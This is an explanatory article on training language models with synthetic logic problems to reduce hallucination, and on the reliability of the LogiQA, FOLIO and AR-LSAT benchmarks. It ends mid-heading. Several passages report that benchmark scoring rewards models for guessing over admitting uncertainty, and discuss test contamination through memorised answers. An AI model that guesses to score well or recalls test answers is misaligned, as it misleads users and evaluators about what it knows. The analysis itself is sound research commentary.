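# Synthetic Logic Datasets as a Remedy for Hallucination in Language Models, and the Limits of LogiQA, FOLIO and AR-LSAT

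## What is a logic-based hallucination, and why might training on logic reduce it?

Large language models learn to predict text, and they write fluently whether or not what they write is correct. Researchers call the errors hallucinations. The best-known hallucinations are invented facts, but models also contradict themselves and draw conclusions that do not follow. In a standard example, the question-answering model Macaw answered Yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?", but No to "Does a magpie have wings?" One proposed remedy for such logical errors is to train models on large sets of logic problems, either written by experts or generated by programs.

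This version of the example comes from the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025). The survey cites *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022), where the bird is a sparrow and the last question is about its feet, but the pattern of answers is the same. Macaw was a strong model for its time. *General-Purpose Question-Answering with Macaw* (Tafjord and Clark, 2021) reported that it beat GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, by over ten percentage points on 300 challenge questions. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) found similar inconsistencies when it tested Macaw on thousands of yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants and checked the answers against rules such as "X is a bird, so X has wings". When Macaw's answers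 met a rule's condition, they broke the rule about 27% of the time.

### Three ways to be wrong

Macaw's last answer is false, since magpies do have wings, and it is also inconsistent with the other two answers. Which fault one sees depends on what one compares the answer with. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2023) gives examples of three comparisons: with the facts, with a source text, and with the model's own earlier steps. In the first, a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone, which is false. In the second, a model summarises a passage that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region, but writes "mountain ranges" instead, which the passage does not support. In the third, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2x = 8, then divides by 2 and concludes that x = 3, which does not follow.

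In the broad sense, all three are hallucinations. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, which counts only conflicts with the training data or the input and treats truth as a separate matter. Under this definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. A model does hallucinate if it reads a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and answers "Paris" when asked what the document says, even though the Games were in Paris. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures. A claim that some training "reduces hallucination" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the test compared the model's answers with its training data,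 its input or the facts.

*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu et al., 2025) sorts hallucinations by what might fix them. Knowledge-based hallucinations lack factual support, so the natural remedy is to look up the facts. In a logic-based hallucination, the facts may be correct, but the output is unreliable because the model inferred incorrectly, reached an inconsistent conclusion or misread the context. The equation above is a purely logic-based case, since no missing fact explains the error.

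Li and colleagues include more than formal logical errors, because everyday reasoning relies on context and unspoken assumptions. For example, "A bird has wings" does not quite mean that every bird has wings, so Kassner and colleagues treat such rules as soft. Similarly, a person who says that birds fly and penguins don't has not contradicted himself. There is no apparent exception for magpies, so Macaw's No is plainly unreasonable, though a strict logician could decline to call it a contradiction. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) defines logical inconsistency more narrowly, as contradictory propositions within one response, whatever their factual accuracy. Macaw's answers would not meet that definition, because they came in response to separate questions.

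Most of the remedies for logic-based errors that Li and colleagues review are applied when the model answers a question: prompting it to work step by step, giving it tools such as a calculator, or passing the problem to a symbolic solver. Training on logic problems instead changes the model itself.

### One hard problem, or several easy ones

Cheng and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can be better at logic. One is answering a single difficult problem correctly, where the model must combine many premises. The other is logical consistency, which means that the model's answers to related questions can all be true together. A model can be inconsistent even on easy questions. Cheng and colleagues report that Meta's LLaMA-2 70B answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?"

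A model can be consistent and still wrong. Suppose it answers each of the three magpie questions correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. It gets all three right 73% of the time. Of the seven patterns that contain a mistake, only Yes, Yes, No is contradictory (if the rule about wings has no exceptions), and it occurs 8% of the time. In the remaining 19% of cases, the model makes at least one mistake but stays consistent, for example by denying both that a magpie is a bird and that it has wings. A consistency test would therefore miss most of the cases in which this model is wrong.

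Enforcing consistency can also introduce errors. Kassner and colleagues added a solver to Macaw that flipped answers to reduce rule violations. Accuracy rose overall, but the solver also overturned the correct answer that a rat is not a cat, because rats catch mice and have tails. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) identifies a similar problem in training. A model can avoid the penalty for breaking the rule "if it is a bird, it has wings" by answering that a bird has wings but is not a bird, so the method has to add known facts to the rules.

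The two abilities also have different requirements. Mitchell and colleagues asked Macaw each question separately, so the model never had its earlier answers as premises. In another case, Macaw wrongly answered that a swallow has gills, and Kassner and colleagues got the right answer by adding to the prompt the model's own earlier statement that a swallow is not a fish. Macaw could draw the right conclusion when the prompt included the premise, but it had failed to supply that premise itself. Training on problems that state every premise may not give a model practice in doing so.

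### Deduction, labels and training

Most logic datasets consist of deduction, which means deriving a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives this example: all apples are red, this fruit is an apple, so this fruit is red. The first premise is false, since many apples are green, but the step is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises. A step can also be invalid even though every statement in it is true, as in "all birds are animals, magpies are animals, therefore magpies are birds". First-order logic, a formal language with predicates, "and", "or", "not", "if-then", "all" and "some", defines validity exactly, so a program can check the step about apples without any information about fruit. But because validity doesn't depend on whether the premises are true, a model with flawless logic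 could still reason from an invented fact.

Many datasets use three labels for conclusions: True, False and Unknown. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the premises are that metals conduct electricity, anything made of iron is metal, and nails are made of iron. "Nails conduct electricity" is True and "Nails cannot conduct electricity" is False. "Nails rust" is Unknown because the premises do not mention rust, and outside knowledge about nails does not count. Unknown is the label closest to hallucination because it marks a conclusion that the text does not support. Some datasets instead adopt a closed-world assumption, under which anything the premises fail to prove is false.

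Developers use such problems in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train a model further to reproduce example answers, such as a solution to the nail problem that writes out each step from nails to iron to metal to electricity. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solution and receives a reward if a verifier, a program that checks answers, accepts it. For a seating puzzle, the verifier would test the proposed seating against every clue.

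An out-of-distribution test checks whether a model has learned logic or only the look of its training problems. It uses problems that follow the same rules but were produced differently. For example, a model trained on machine-made sentences about nails might have to answer a question from a law-school admission test. Such tests help to expose statistical shortcuts, which are surface features that correlate with the right answer. If "not" usually accompanied the label False in training, a model could score well by looking for "not".

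### The argument for training on logic

The case for the remedy comes down to four premises.

1. Some hallucinations come from faulty inference, and not from missing knowledge.
2. Human-written text, from which models learn most of what they learn, contains too little clean inference.
3. Curated problems (those that people write or collect) or synthetic ones (those that a program or a model produces) can supply it.
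4. The skill then carries over to ordinary use.

The argument's first premise comes from work on hallucination. The other three come from work on reasoning, above all *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, by Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), a team centred on Hitachi. They built FLDx2, a program-generated corpus of multi-step deductions. Their stated aim is to improve reasoning, and reducing hallucinations would be a further step.

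Much hallucination clearly comes from missing knowledge rather than faulty inference. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The model could not have worked out a stranger's birthday by deduction. The paper's analysis implies that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong immediately after that training. But when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 instead of 1 in ten trials. Missing knowledge does not explain that error, since everything the model needed was in the prompt, though it is debatable whether miscounting letters is a failure of inference or of reading.

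Kalai and colleagues also offer a competing explanation for why such errors persist. Most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than abstaining, and developers who tune models to those benchmarks teach them to guess. On a logic problem, a model may assert a conclusion from insufficient premises because it cannot tell that they are insufficient, or because it has been rewarded for guessing. Training on problems labeled Unknown might reduce errors from either cause, but the improvement would reflect better logic only in the first case. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could put every relevant fact in the prompt and count the errors that remain, then reward abstention, without any logic training, and count again.

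Morishita and colleagues argue that human text contains too little clean inference. They cite research that found fallacies and biases in online debates, and psychological work suggesting that people usually think reflexively. Cheng and colleagues repeat the claim but cite Morishita and colleagues for it, so the second paper is not independent evidence. The support is also indirect, because debates are only one part of the training data, alongside textbooks, proofs and computer code. Counting the sound multi-step arguments in actual training data would test the claim more directly. So would comparing models that differ only in how much mathematics and code they were trained on. If a shortage of clean inference is the problem, extra logic problems should most help the models trained on the least mathematics and code.

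Morishita and colleagues argue for using artificial problems over natural ones. If a model sees many correct inferences of the form "F; if F then G; therefore G", but all of them are about the Earth and its gravity, it could learn the narrower rule that one may conclude G when F and G mention the Earth. Only examples with arbitrary content, such as statements about a "Foo star", indicate that the content does not matter. A program can produce these in any quantity and with known answers, whereas experts write problems slowly.

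A weakness of training on synthetic logic is that its arbitrary content is mostly false or meaningless. Kalai and colleagues cite a result by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) that fine-tuning on novel information can at first lower hallucination rates and later raise them. Training on made-up content might therefore improve a model's inference but damage its knowledge, and Morishita and colleagues use a method to prevent forgetting because of this risk. Relevant evidence would include the rate of wrong labels in a dataset, trained models' scores on fresh problems with new wording, and their scores on plain factual questions before and after training.

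**Carrying over to ordinary use** seems the most doubtful of the four. Ordinary questions rarely state all their premises. Cheng and colleagues relay an example: when a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge; Harry reads *Walden*; does Harry gain knowledge? A symbolic solver returns "uncertain" because the premises don't state that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book. A model that had learned to answer Unknown whenever a premise is missing would do the same, and it would be less useful than before.

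Transfer occurs when training on one task changes performance on another. Evidence for it comes from out-of-distribution logic tests, which are closest to the training problems, and from tests of mathematics, coding and general question-answering, which are further away. A model could improve on all of these and still contradict itself and invent facts as often as before, since Liu and colleagues list consistency and out-of-distribution performance as measures distinct from accuracy. To test whether logic training reduces hallucination, researchers therefore need to count contradictions and invented facts separately, both in a model trained on logic and in an otherwise identical model given the same amount of further training on something else.

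## What do LogiQA, FOLIO and AR-LSAT test, and what does a high score on them show?

Researchers usually measure a model's logical ability by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. LogiQA, FOLIO and AR-LSAT are among the most widely used. All three are curated datasets with separate parts for training and testing models.

### The three datasets

LogiQA consists of questions that experts wrote to select Chinese civil servants. Each question has a short passage and four options. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020) downloaded 13,918 questions, removed duplicates and those that relied on pictures or tables, and kept 8,678, which five translators put into English. Their paper, *LogiQA*, describes an 80/10/10 split, but *Modeling Hierarchical Reasoning Chains by Linking Discourse Units and Key Phrases* (2023) reports 7,376 questions for training, 651 for development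 and 651 for testing.

In one question, Mark either went to the gym last night or visited his teacher Tony. If he drove, he did not go to the gym. He would visit Tony only if they had an appointment, and they had none. Mark therefore did not visit Tony, so he went to the gym, which means he did not drive. The correct option is "Mark didn't drive last night".

Liu, Cui and colleagues sort the test questions into five kinds of deduction, such as reasoning with "all" and "some" or with "only if". Some questions also depend on what words normally mean, which logic alone can't settle. One defines children's products as those intended for play or use by children of 12 or younger, and asks which option qualifies. The official answer is comic books for ten-year-olds, not milk powder for babies. A reader could fairly object that milk powder is intended for babies to use, so the answer depends on the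 normal meaning of "use".

A later version, LogiQA 2.0, has 15,937 entries in Chinese and English, according to the survey by Liu, Fu and colleagues. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) describes its two formats, multiple choice and one in which the model decides whether given premises support a conclusion.

For *FOLIO*, Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had computer-science students and researchers write 487 "stories", each a set of premises, with 1,430 conclusions to judge True, False or Unknown. Each English sentence is paired with a formula in first-order logic. The dataset has 1,001 conclusions for training, 203 for validation and 226 for testing, and all conclusions about one story are in the same part.

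In one story, there are six types of wild turkey, and Tom is a wild turkey. Further premises rule out Eastern, Osceola, Gould's, Merriam's and Rio Grande for Tom, so by elimination "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is True. "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is False, because a premise rules it out. "Joey is a wild turkey" is Unknown, because no premise mentions Joey. In words, the formula for the first premise is "for every x, if x is a wild turkey, then x is Eastern, or Osceola, or Gould's", and so on through the six types. A solver given the formulas can reach the same three labels.

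For 304 of FOLIO's stories, the writers started from random Wikipedia pages. For the other 183, a program first generated abstract templates by chaining syllogisms (arguments with two premises), and the writers then filled in everyday content. FOLIO's structure is therefore partly synthetic, though people wrote all its sentences.

AR-LSAT consists of "logic games" from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which American law schools use to select students. In *AR-LSAT*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2021) collected 2,046 questions from nearly 90 tests held between 1991 and 2016, and split them into 1,585 for training, 231 for development and 230 for testing. In each game, the test-taker must follow a set of rules to put people in order, divide them into groups or assign them to, for example, days of the week. Each game has several questions, with five options per question.

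In one game, Fernando, Ginny, Hakim, Juanita and Kevin each perform once at a piano recital. Ginny performs before Fernando, Kevin performs before both Hakim and Juanita, and Hakim performs immediately before or after Fernando. If Juanita performs before Ginny, which option could be true? Kevin, Juanita, Ginny and Fernando must now perform in that order. Hakim must be next to Fernando, so those two take the last two places, in either order. Fernando is fourth in one of the two resulting orders, so "Fernando performs fourth" could be true. The other options, such as "Hakim performs third", fail in both.

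The answer to a "could be true" question must hold in at least one arrangement that satisfies every rule, while the answer to a "must be true" question must hold in all such arrangements. Each type makes up about a quarter of the test questions. The "could be true" questions come close to testing logical consistency, since answering them means checking whether a set of statements can all be true together.

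The LSAT no longer contains logic games. *Lost in the Logic* (Malik, 2024) reported that they would be removed from August 2024. The April 2025 test, which *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) gave to eight models, has 50 questions on logical reasoning and 27 on reading comprehension. AR-LSAT is still a good set of puzzles, but researchers can't add puzzles from new exams.

### Near chance, then near the ceiling

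Early language models did badly on all three datasets. RoBERTa, a model from 2019, got 35.31% on LogiQA and 23.1% on AR-LSAT, even after fine-tuning on each dataset's training questions. GPT-4 did much better on FOLIO than on logic games, where it got about 35% when it reasoned step by step.

Most of the later scores come from two sources. Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023) combined 12 logic datasets into one evaluation, *GLoRE*, and have since added newer models. One of these, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, writes out long reasoning before it answers and scored 85.70% on LogiQA 2.0 and 92.35% on AR-LSAT. In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 95.65% on AR-LSAT (220 of 230 questions) when given three worked examples.

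| Dataset | Guessing | Earlier model | People | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 25% | 35.3% (RoBERTa) | 86% | 85.7% (QwQ-32B, on LogiQA 2.0) |
| FOLIO | 33% | 64.2% (GPT-4) | 96% experts, 62% non-experts | 80.7% (fine-tuned GPT-4) |
| AR-LSAT | 20% | 23.1% (RoBERTa) | 59.7% | 95.7% (Kimi-K2.5) |

The FOLIO score of 80.7% comes from *LLM-ARC* (Kalyanpur, Saravanakumar and colleagues, 2024). The paper also reports 74.1% for GPT-4 Turbo with step-by-step prompting and 88.32% for a system that combined GPT-4 with a logic solver. These models are several generations old, so the figures understate what current models could do.

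The human score of 59.7% on AR-LSAT comes from ten undergraduates who had never trained for the LSAT, and the 86% on LogiQA comes from three postgraduates. A model that beats these scores may still do worse than a well-prepared candidate.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It can then no longer show much improvement from logic training or anything else. AR-LSAT is saturated for the strongest models but not for small ones.

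Accuracy also hides the error that matters most for hallucination, answering True when the conclusion is Unknown. This error counts the same as the overcautious one of answering Unknown when the conclusion is True. FOLIO's test set has 87 True conclusions, 78 False and 61 Unknown, so a model that never answered Unknown could still score 73%, well above GPT-4's 64.2%. To learn whether training makes a model less prone to unsupported conclusions, researchers would have to report accuracy on the Unknown items separately.

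### How much of a difference is noise?

The test sets are small, so scores on them are imprecise. The 95% interval for accuracy p on n questions is about p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy, that is ±6.5 percentage points for AR-LSAT's 230 test questions and ±3.8 for LogiQA's 651. FOLIO's test set isn't public, according to *LINC* (2023), so researchers often use the validation set instead. The public file has 204 validation questions, which gives ±6.9 points.

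A method that raises AR-LSAT accuracy from 50% to 54% may therefore have had no effect. The interval narrows as accuracy approaches 100%, to about 2.6 points for Kimi-K2.5, but that model's 3.3-point lead over QwQ-32B could easily be due to chance. Comparing two models question by question measures the difference between them more precisely than comparing their totals, because most of the noise comes from questions that both get right or both get wrong.

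However, the formula assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about the same game or story are not. A logic game typically has five or six questions, so AR-LSAT's test set contains only about 40 games, and a model that misreads one rule may miss every question about that game. FOLIO has the same problem, with about three conclusions per story. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the formula gives.

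### Wrong labels

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked FOLIO's validation set by hand and corrected 17 (8.4%) of its True, False and Unknown labels. Wrong formulas were much more common, appearing in 117 of 275 entries (42.5%). In 17.8% of entries, the English sentence had more than one defensible translation into logic.

FOLIO's creators used the formulas to check the labels, but when Brunello and colleagues ran a solver on the original formulas, its answer differed from the published label 18% of the time. *LINC* reported only 8 such mismatches among the 204 validation questions, along with 14 questions that had other faults, such as unbalanced parentheses. FOLIO has existed in at least two versions, which may explain part of the difference. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) also lists seven questions in the training set that have faulty annotations.

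If 8.4% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reasoner would score about 92% on the validation set. The 88.32% from Kalyanpur and colleagues would then be close to the maximum, and a score of 97% would be suspicious. Human experts reached 95.98%, but on the test set, where the labels may be cleaner.

The wrong formulas have a bigger effect when the task is to translate English into logic. Brunello and colleagues scored three models against both the original and the corrected formulas, and accuracy was 11 to 23 points higher with the corrected ones. Google's Gemma 4 31B went from 50.9% to 74.2%. Some of the gain may come from the researchers' corrections to the list of predicates that the models had to use. These gains don't carry over to the True, False and Unknown task.

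Some FOLIO problems have the same kind of gap as the question about Harry and *Walden*. In an example from Kalyanpur and colleagues, the premises leave out the fact that managers are employees, so a model that uses only the text could be marked wrong.

Ni and colleagues found annotation errors in AR-LSAT and built a corrected test set of 229 questions. Kimi-K2.5 missed only ten questions on the original test set, so even a few wrong answers in the key would account for a large share of its apparent mistakes.

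### Clues in the options

A multiple-choice question can give away its answer. To measure this in LogiQA, Liu, Cui and colleagues hid the passage from RoBERTa and left only the question and the options. Accuracy fell from 35.31% to 28.92%, and they concluded that the bias was weak. Without the passage, RoBERTa beat guessing by only 3.9 points, but that was more than a third of its 10.3-point lead over guessing with the passage. A stronger model might find clues that RoBERTa missed, so the test would be worth repeating on current models.

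The order of the options seems to matter less. Ku shuffled the answers to LSAT questions and found no meaningful effect on reasoning models, including two small ones.

The format can also help in a more legitimate way. Ni and colleagues had GPT-4 translate each logic game into a program 20 times and ran each program through a solver. They discarded a program unless exactly one option fitted the question under it, then took a vote among the rest. Accuracy was 78.43% with this filter and 45.13% without it. The filter removes many bad translations, but it relies on the exam's guarantee that exactly one option is right. There is no such guarantee when someone asks an assistant which of five work schedules are feasible, since the answer may be three of them or none.

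### Did the models see the answers in training?

Contamination means that test questions appeared in a model's training data, so the model may remember answers instead of working them out. All three datasets have been online for years. OpenAI disclosed that 39% of its own LSAT evaluation data was in GPT-4's training data, as Malik notes, though the company concluded that this made little difference.

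Malik tested for memorisation on 413 logic-game questions by moving the right answer to each of the five positions. A model that had memorised the answer letters should do better when the right answer is in its original position. GPT-4 scored 32.2% with the answers in their original positions and 33% across all positions, which is decent evidence that it had not memorised the letters. The test is less informative for a model that scores 95%, which could remember the text of the right option and recognise it in any position.

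GLoRE uses newer questions instead. Its LogiQA22 dataset contains 1,354 questions from the 2022 civil-service exams, in the same format as LogiQA 2.0. GPT-4's score fell from 72.25% on LogiQA 2.0 to 58.49% on LogiQA22, a drop far larger than sampling error.

Such a drop could come from memorising the older questions or from a change in the exam. Liu, Teng and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and describe GPT-4 as sensitive to the distribution of the data. RoBERTa's results support this explanation. Its score also fell, from 48.76% to 33.22%, although its original training predates the English translation of LogiQA and so cannot have included the test questions. The newer questions must be harder for RoBERTa, or at least different from the ones it was fine-tuned on.

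QwQ-32B scored about the same on both, with 85.70% and 86.30%. It may reason more robustly than GPT-4, but it may also have seen LogiQA22 questions during training, which GPT-4 had not. According to Ku, QwQ-32B's training data runs to November 2024, well after the 2022 exams.

Ku provides the cleanest check for contamination, because every model in that study had a training cutoff before the April 2025 LSAT. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly. GPT-5 scored 98.7%, almost the same as its 98.8% on 1,037 questions from earlier tests, so familiarity with old tests does not seem to have inflated its score on them. The result makes it more plausible that high AR-LSAT scores reflect real ability, but it does not measure contamination in AR-LSAT, because these tests contain no logic games.

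### Do such datasets limit generalisation?

Critics complain that these datasets limit generalisation, which can mean two independent things. A model trained on a dataset with a single format may learn the format, and a high score on a test cannot show whether the skill extends beyond that test.

The complaint about training has some support. RoBERTa's score fell on LogiQA22 even though the exam, the language and the number of options stayed the same. GLoRE describes no separate training set for LogiQA22, so RoBERTa had presumably learned from LogiQA 2.0, and what it learned did not carry over even to a later year of the same exam. Results on FOLIO also hint at this problem. GPT-4, which had seen only eight examples, scored 75.43% on the stories from Wikipedia and 53.10% on those built from templates. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on FOLIO's training set, did slightly better on the template stories.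 Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest that it had learned some of the templates' patterns.

RoBERTa is tiny by current standards, so a modern model might not learn as narrowly. The multiple-choice format of LogiQA and AR-LSAT is a more basic concern, because one option is always right and a model trained on them never has a reason to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argued that tests that reward guessing lead models to guess, and multiple-choice training would do the same. FOLIO avoids this with its Unknown label, but it has only about 1,000 training problems.

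Converting the questions to another format would be fairly easy, as LogiQA 2.0 shows, so the format is a weaker objection than the shortage of problems. The format objection also isn't specific to curated datasets, since a program that writes every problem from the same few templates would have the same fault.

The meaning of a high AR-LSAT score depends on whether the model has trained on logic games. A model that trained on AR-LSAT's 1,585 training questions and does well on the 230 test questions may have learned only to solve logic games. If a model has never trained on logic games and still does well, its skill has extended beyond its training, and AR-LSAT has served as an out-of-distribution test. Outsiders don't know which case applies to most leading models.

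This is why the datasets are more useful in controlled experiments than in rankings. If training a model on program-generated logic raised its FOLIO score by ten points, that would be evidence of transfer, at least to other logic problems in English, because researchers would know what the extra training contained and the test problems came from a different source. FOLIO and AR-LSAT could also help measure logical consistency, since both include several questions about the same premises.

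### Why researchers still use them

The best argument for these datasets is that people wrote their text. FOLIO has a vocabulary of 4,351 words, whereas RuleTaker, a synthetic dataset with about 500,000 problems, has 101. A model that can follow logic only in RuleTaker's sentences would be of little use, and testing it on FOLIO would reveal that limitation.

Exam questions also come with a rough measure of difficulty because people have taken the exams, but it is uncertain how far this measure applies to models. Malik found that GPT-4 did better on the games that people rate as easier, scoring 39.1% on the easiest problems and 33% overall. Another study, discussed below, found no such pattern.

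Finally, the datasets let researchers compare their results with earlier work. *Matrix as Plan* (2026) tests a new reasoning method on the same FOLIO and AR-LSAT questions as two earlier methods, to make the comparison fair. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) chose LogiQA partly because earlier studies had used it. Its models have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a test that is too easy for the strongest models can still be informative about models of that size.

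### LogiEval and broader coverage

One response to narrow tests is to combine many kinds of question. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, built LogiEval from 6,235 questions in ten task formats. The questions come from the Chinese civil-service exam, the LSAT, business-school and banking exams, and aptitude tests. Besides deduction, it covers induction, analogy and abduction (inferring the best explanation).

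Seven reasoning models from 2025 scored between 78% and 82% overall, but their results on individual question formats varied much more. Grok 3 got 91.67% on "artificial language" questions, which involve decoding invented words, but only 51.86% on syllogisms. Every model got at least 94% on "essential part" questions, which ask what a thing cannot do without. These differences would not be visible from an overall score alone or from a benchmark with only one format.

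The syllogism result is surprising because syllogisms are among the simplest deductions. The models scored 52% to 55% on these five-option questions, which is weak but far above the 20% that guessing would give, although the paper calls the scores near-random.

Liu, Ding and colleagues also argue that models and people find different questions hard. In one comparison, the models correctly answered 86% of the questions that only 18% of people got right, and none of those that 63% of people got right. But each group had only seven questions, so this is weak evidence against Malik's finding.

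To counter saturation, LogiEval also includes a harder subset, LogiEval-Hard, selected from questions that a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, got wrong. Average accuracy on it was 37.97%. This method can also select questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that answers them correctly is marked as failing. Across all of LogiEval, every model missed the same 18.3% of questions, or about 1,140. If 5% of the official answers were wrong, those roughly 310 questions could make up more than a quarter of the shared failures. Someone would need to check the hard questions by hand, as Brunello and colleagues did for FOLIO, before treating the low scores as evidence of a limit on models' reasoning.

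## How does a program write logic problems whose answers are certain?

People who write logic problems make mistakes in the answer key, as the corrections to FOLIO showed. A program can do better because it works with formulas, whose consequences it can compute, and translates them into English only at the end. Some programs write the facts and then compute what follows from them, while others write a proof and then turn it into a problem.

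### Facts first: RuleTaker

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced RuleTaker, whose program starts by drawing up to 16 facts and up to nine if-then statements at random. In one problem, Bob is big, big people are rough, and all rough people are green. The program applies every if-then statement to every fact until no new facts follow. This shows that "Bob is green" is True and that the proof takes two steps. The program then writes everything in English using three simple sentence patterns.

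The original RuleTaker adopts the closed-world assumption, so its only labels are True and False. In the same problem, "Bob is kind" is labeled False because nothing proves it. Such labels teach a model to treat unproven statements as false, when it should notice that the text leaves the question open. A later version of the dataset drops the assumption and labels these statements Unknown.

The method also gives a designer limited control over the proofs. Clark and colleagues could discard sets of facts whose proofs were too short, but they could not choose which kinds of deduction the proofs used.

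### Proof first: FLD and FLDx2

Morishita, Morio and colleagues at Hitachi built FLD (Formal Logic Deduction), the predecessor of FLDx2, by generating a random proof first and then deriving the problem from it. *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (2023) describes the procedure, which the example below follows on a small scale.

The generator begins with a deduction rule picked at random, say "from F and G, conclude 'F and G'". It then looks for a second rule that can use this conclusion as a premise. Modus ponens will do, which is the rule "from F, and 'if F then G', conclude G". Joining the two gives a proof tree with two steps:

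- from A and B, conclude "A and B";
- from "A and B", and "if A and B, then C", conclude C.

The generator can lengthen the tree by adding rules after the last conclusion, or widen it by adding rules that prove one of the starting premises. When it stops, the premises that nothing else proves (here A, B and "if A and B, then C") become the facts of the problem, and the final conclusion C becomes the hypothesis.

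FLD then adds a mix of three kinds of distractors. The first resembles a real premise in its logical form, such as "if not A and B, then C". The second copies a real premise but swaps a word. The third consists of the premises of a separate proof, so a model that starts from them reaches an irrelevant conclusion.

The generator then turns each formula into a sentence by picking a template, such as "If A, then B" or "A leads to B", and fills the letters with random content. The result might be:

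1. The hamburger sings.
2. The lantern is purple.
3. If the hamburger sings and the lantern is purple, then the year ends.
4. The lantern being purple while the hamburger does not sing leads to the year ending.

The hypothesis is "The year ends". The stored solution combines facts 1 and 2, applies fact 3, and gives the label True. Fact 4 is a distractor. To make a False problem from the same tree, the generator negates the hypothesis to "The year does not end", which the proof refutes.

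To make an Unknown problem, the program removes a premise. Suppose it removes fact 2. The lantern may be purple, in which case the year ends, or it may not be purple and the year may not end. Both situations are consistent with the remaining facts, so the answer is Unknown.

Removing a premise does not always make the hypothesis Unknown. Suppose the generator removes fact 1 instead. The lantern is purple, and the hamburger either sings or does not. If it sings, the year ends by fact 3. If it does not, the year ends by fact 4. The hypothesis is still True, because the distractor makes another proof possible. A generator that automatically labelled this problem Unknown would train a model to withhold a conclusion that the text supports. The safe procedure is to run a solver on the finished problem, including the distractors.

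### How certain are the labels?

In the first version of FLD, Morishita and colleagues found logic problems that had contradictory proofs, one establishing the hypothesis and another refuting it. After they fixed these errors, a fine-tuned T5 (an older, small language model) produced correct proofs for 75.8% of test problems, up from 66.4%, so the faulty data had understated the model's ability.

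In *Certify What You Plant*, Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) independently checked a sample of 455 FLDx2 problems with the solver z3 and got the published label every time. Finding no errors in a sample of that size means the true error rate is probably below 0.7%, compared with the 8.4% that Brunello and colleagues corrected in FOLIO's validation set.

But Juran and colleagues checked the formulas, whereas a model is given the English. FLD's templates treat "because" and "since" as interchangeable with "if", so the label on a problem that uses "because" is certain only if the reader takes the word to mean "if". One published problem includes the sentence "because a factotum is sclerotic it will grass factotum". In ordinary English, "because the lantern is purple, the year ends" tells the reader that the lantern is purple, whereas "if the lantern is purple, the year ends" does not. If the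 generator had removed the fact about the lantern, the answer according to the formulas would be Unknown, but a competent reader of the English would answer True.

### Four design principles

Morishita and colleagues designed FLDx2 around four principles, each meant to prevent a model from learning something narrower than logic.

The content of the problems should be arbitrary, so that a model does not tie an inference to one subject, as in the earlier example about the Earth and its gravity. Nobody knows from experience whether the year ends when a lantern is purple, so that question can only be answered from the stated facts. A large vocabulary also helps prevent statistical shortcuts. RuleTaker's problems about people draw on ten names and 14 attributes, so a name could by chance appear more often in True problems than in False ones, and it would recur often enough for a model to learn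 the correlation. In a vocabulary of 100,000 words, any one word is too rare to be much of a clue.

Some problems should have insufficient premises. If every training problem had a complete proof, a model could learn that there is always something to conclude. When Morishita and his team tested GPT-4 on FLD in 2023, it seldom answered Unknown, even when the facts neither proved nor disproved the statement. Of the four principles, this one bears most directly on hallucination. But removing premises makes a problem shorter, so a model could learn that short problems are Unknown unless the number of distractors varies enough to hide the difference.

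The problems should vary in their deduction rules and proof lengths, because a model trained only on two-step proofs by modus ponens may have learned nothing about six-step proofs by contradiction.

The wording should vary as well, so that a model does not depend on the words "if" and "then". Templates can contain other templates, so five ways to write "if F then G" and five ways to write "A and B" give 25 ways to write "if A and B, then C". The evidence that varied wording matters is weak. In the 2023 experiments, a T5 trained on problems with one template per formula and a small vocabulary got 65.3% of proofs right on varied problems, after seeing 300 of them. A T5 trained on varied wording from the start got 66.4%. Morishita and colleagues suggest that models already learn paraphrases from ordinary text. That seems right, and it would make varied wording the least necessary of the four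 principles.

### Why axioms are not enough

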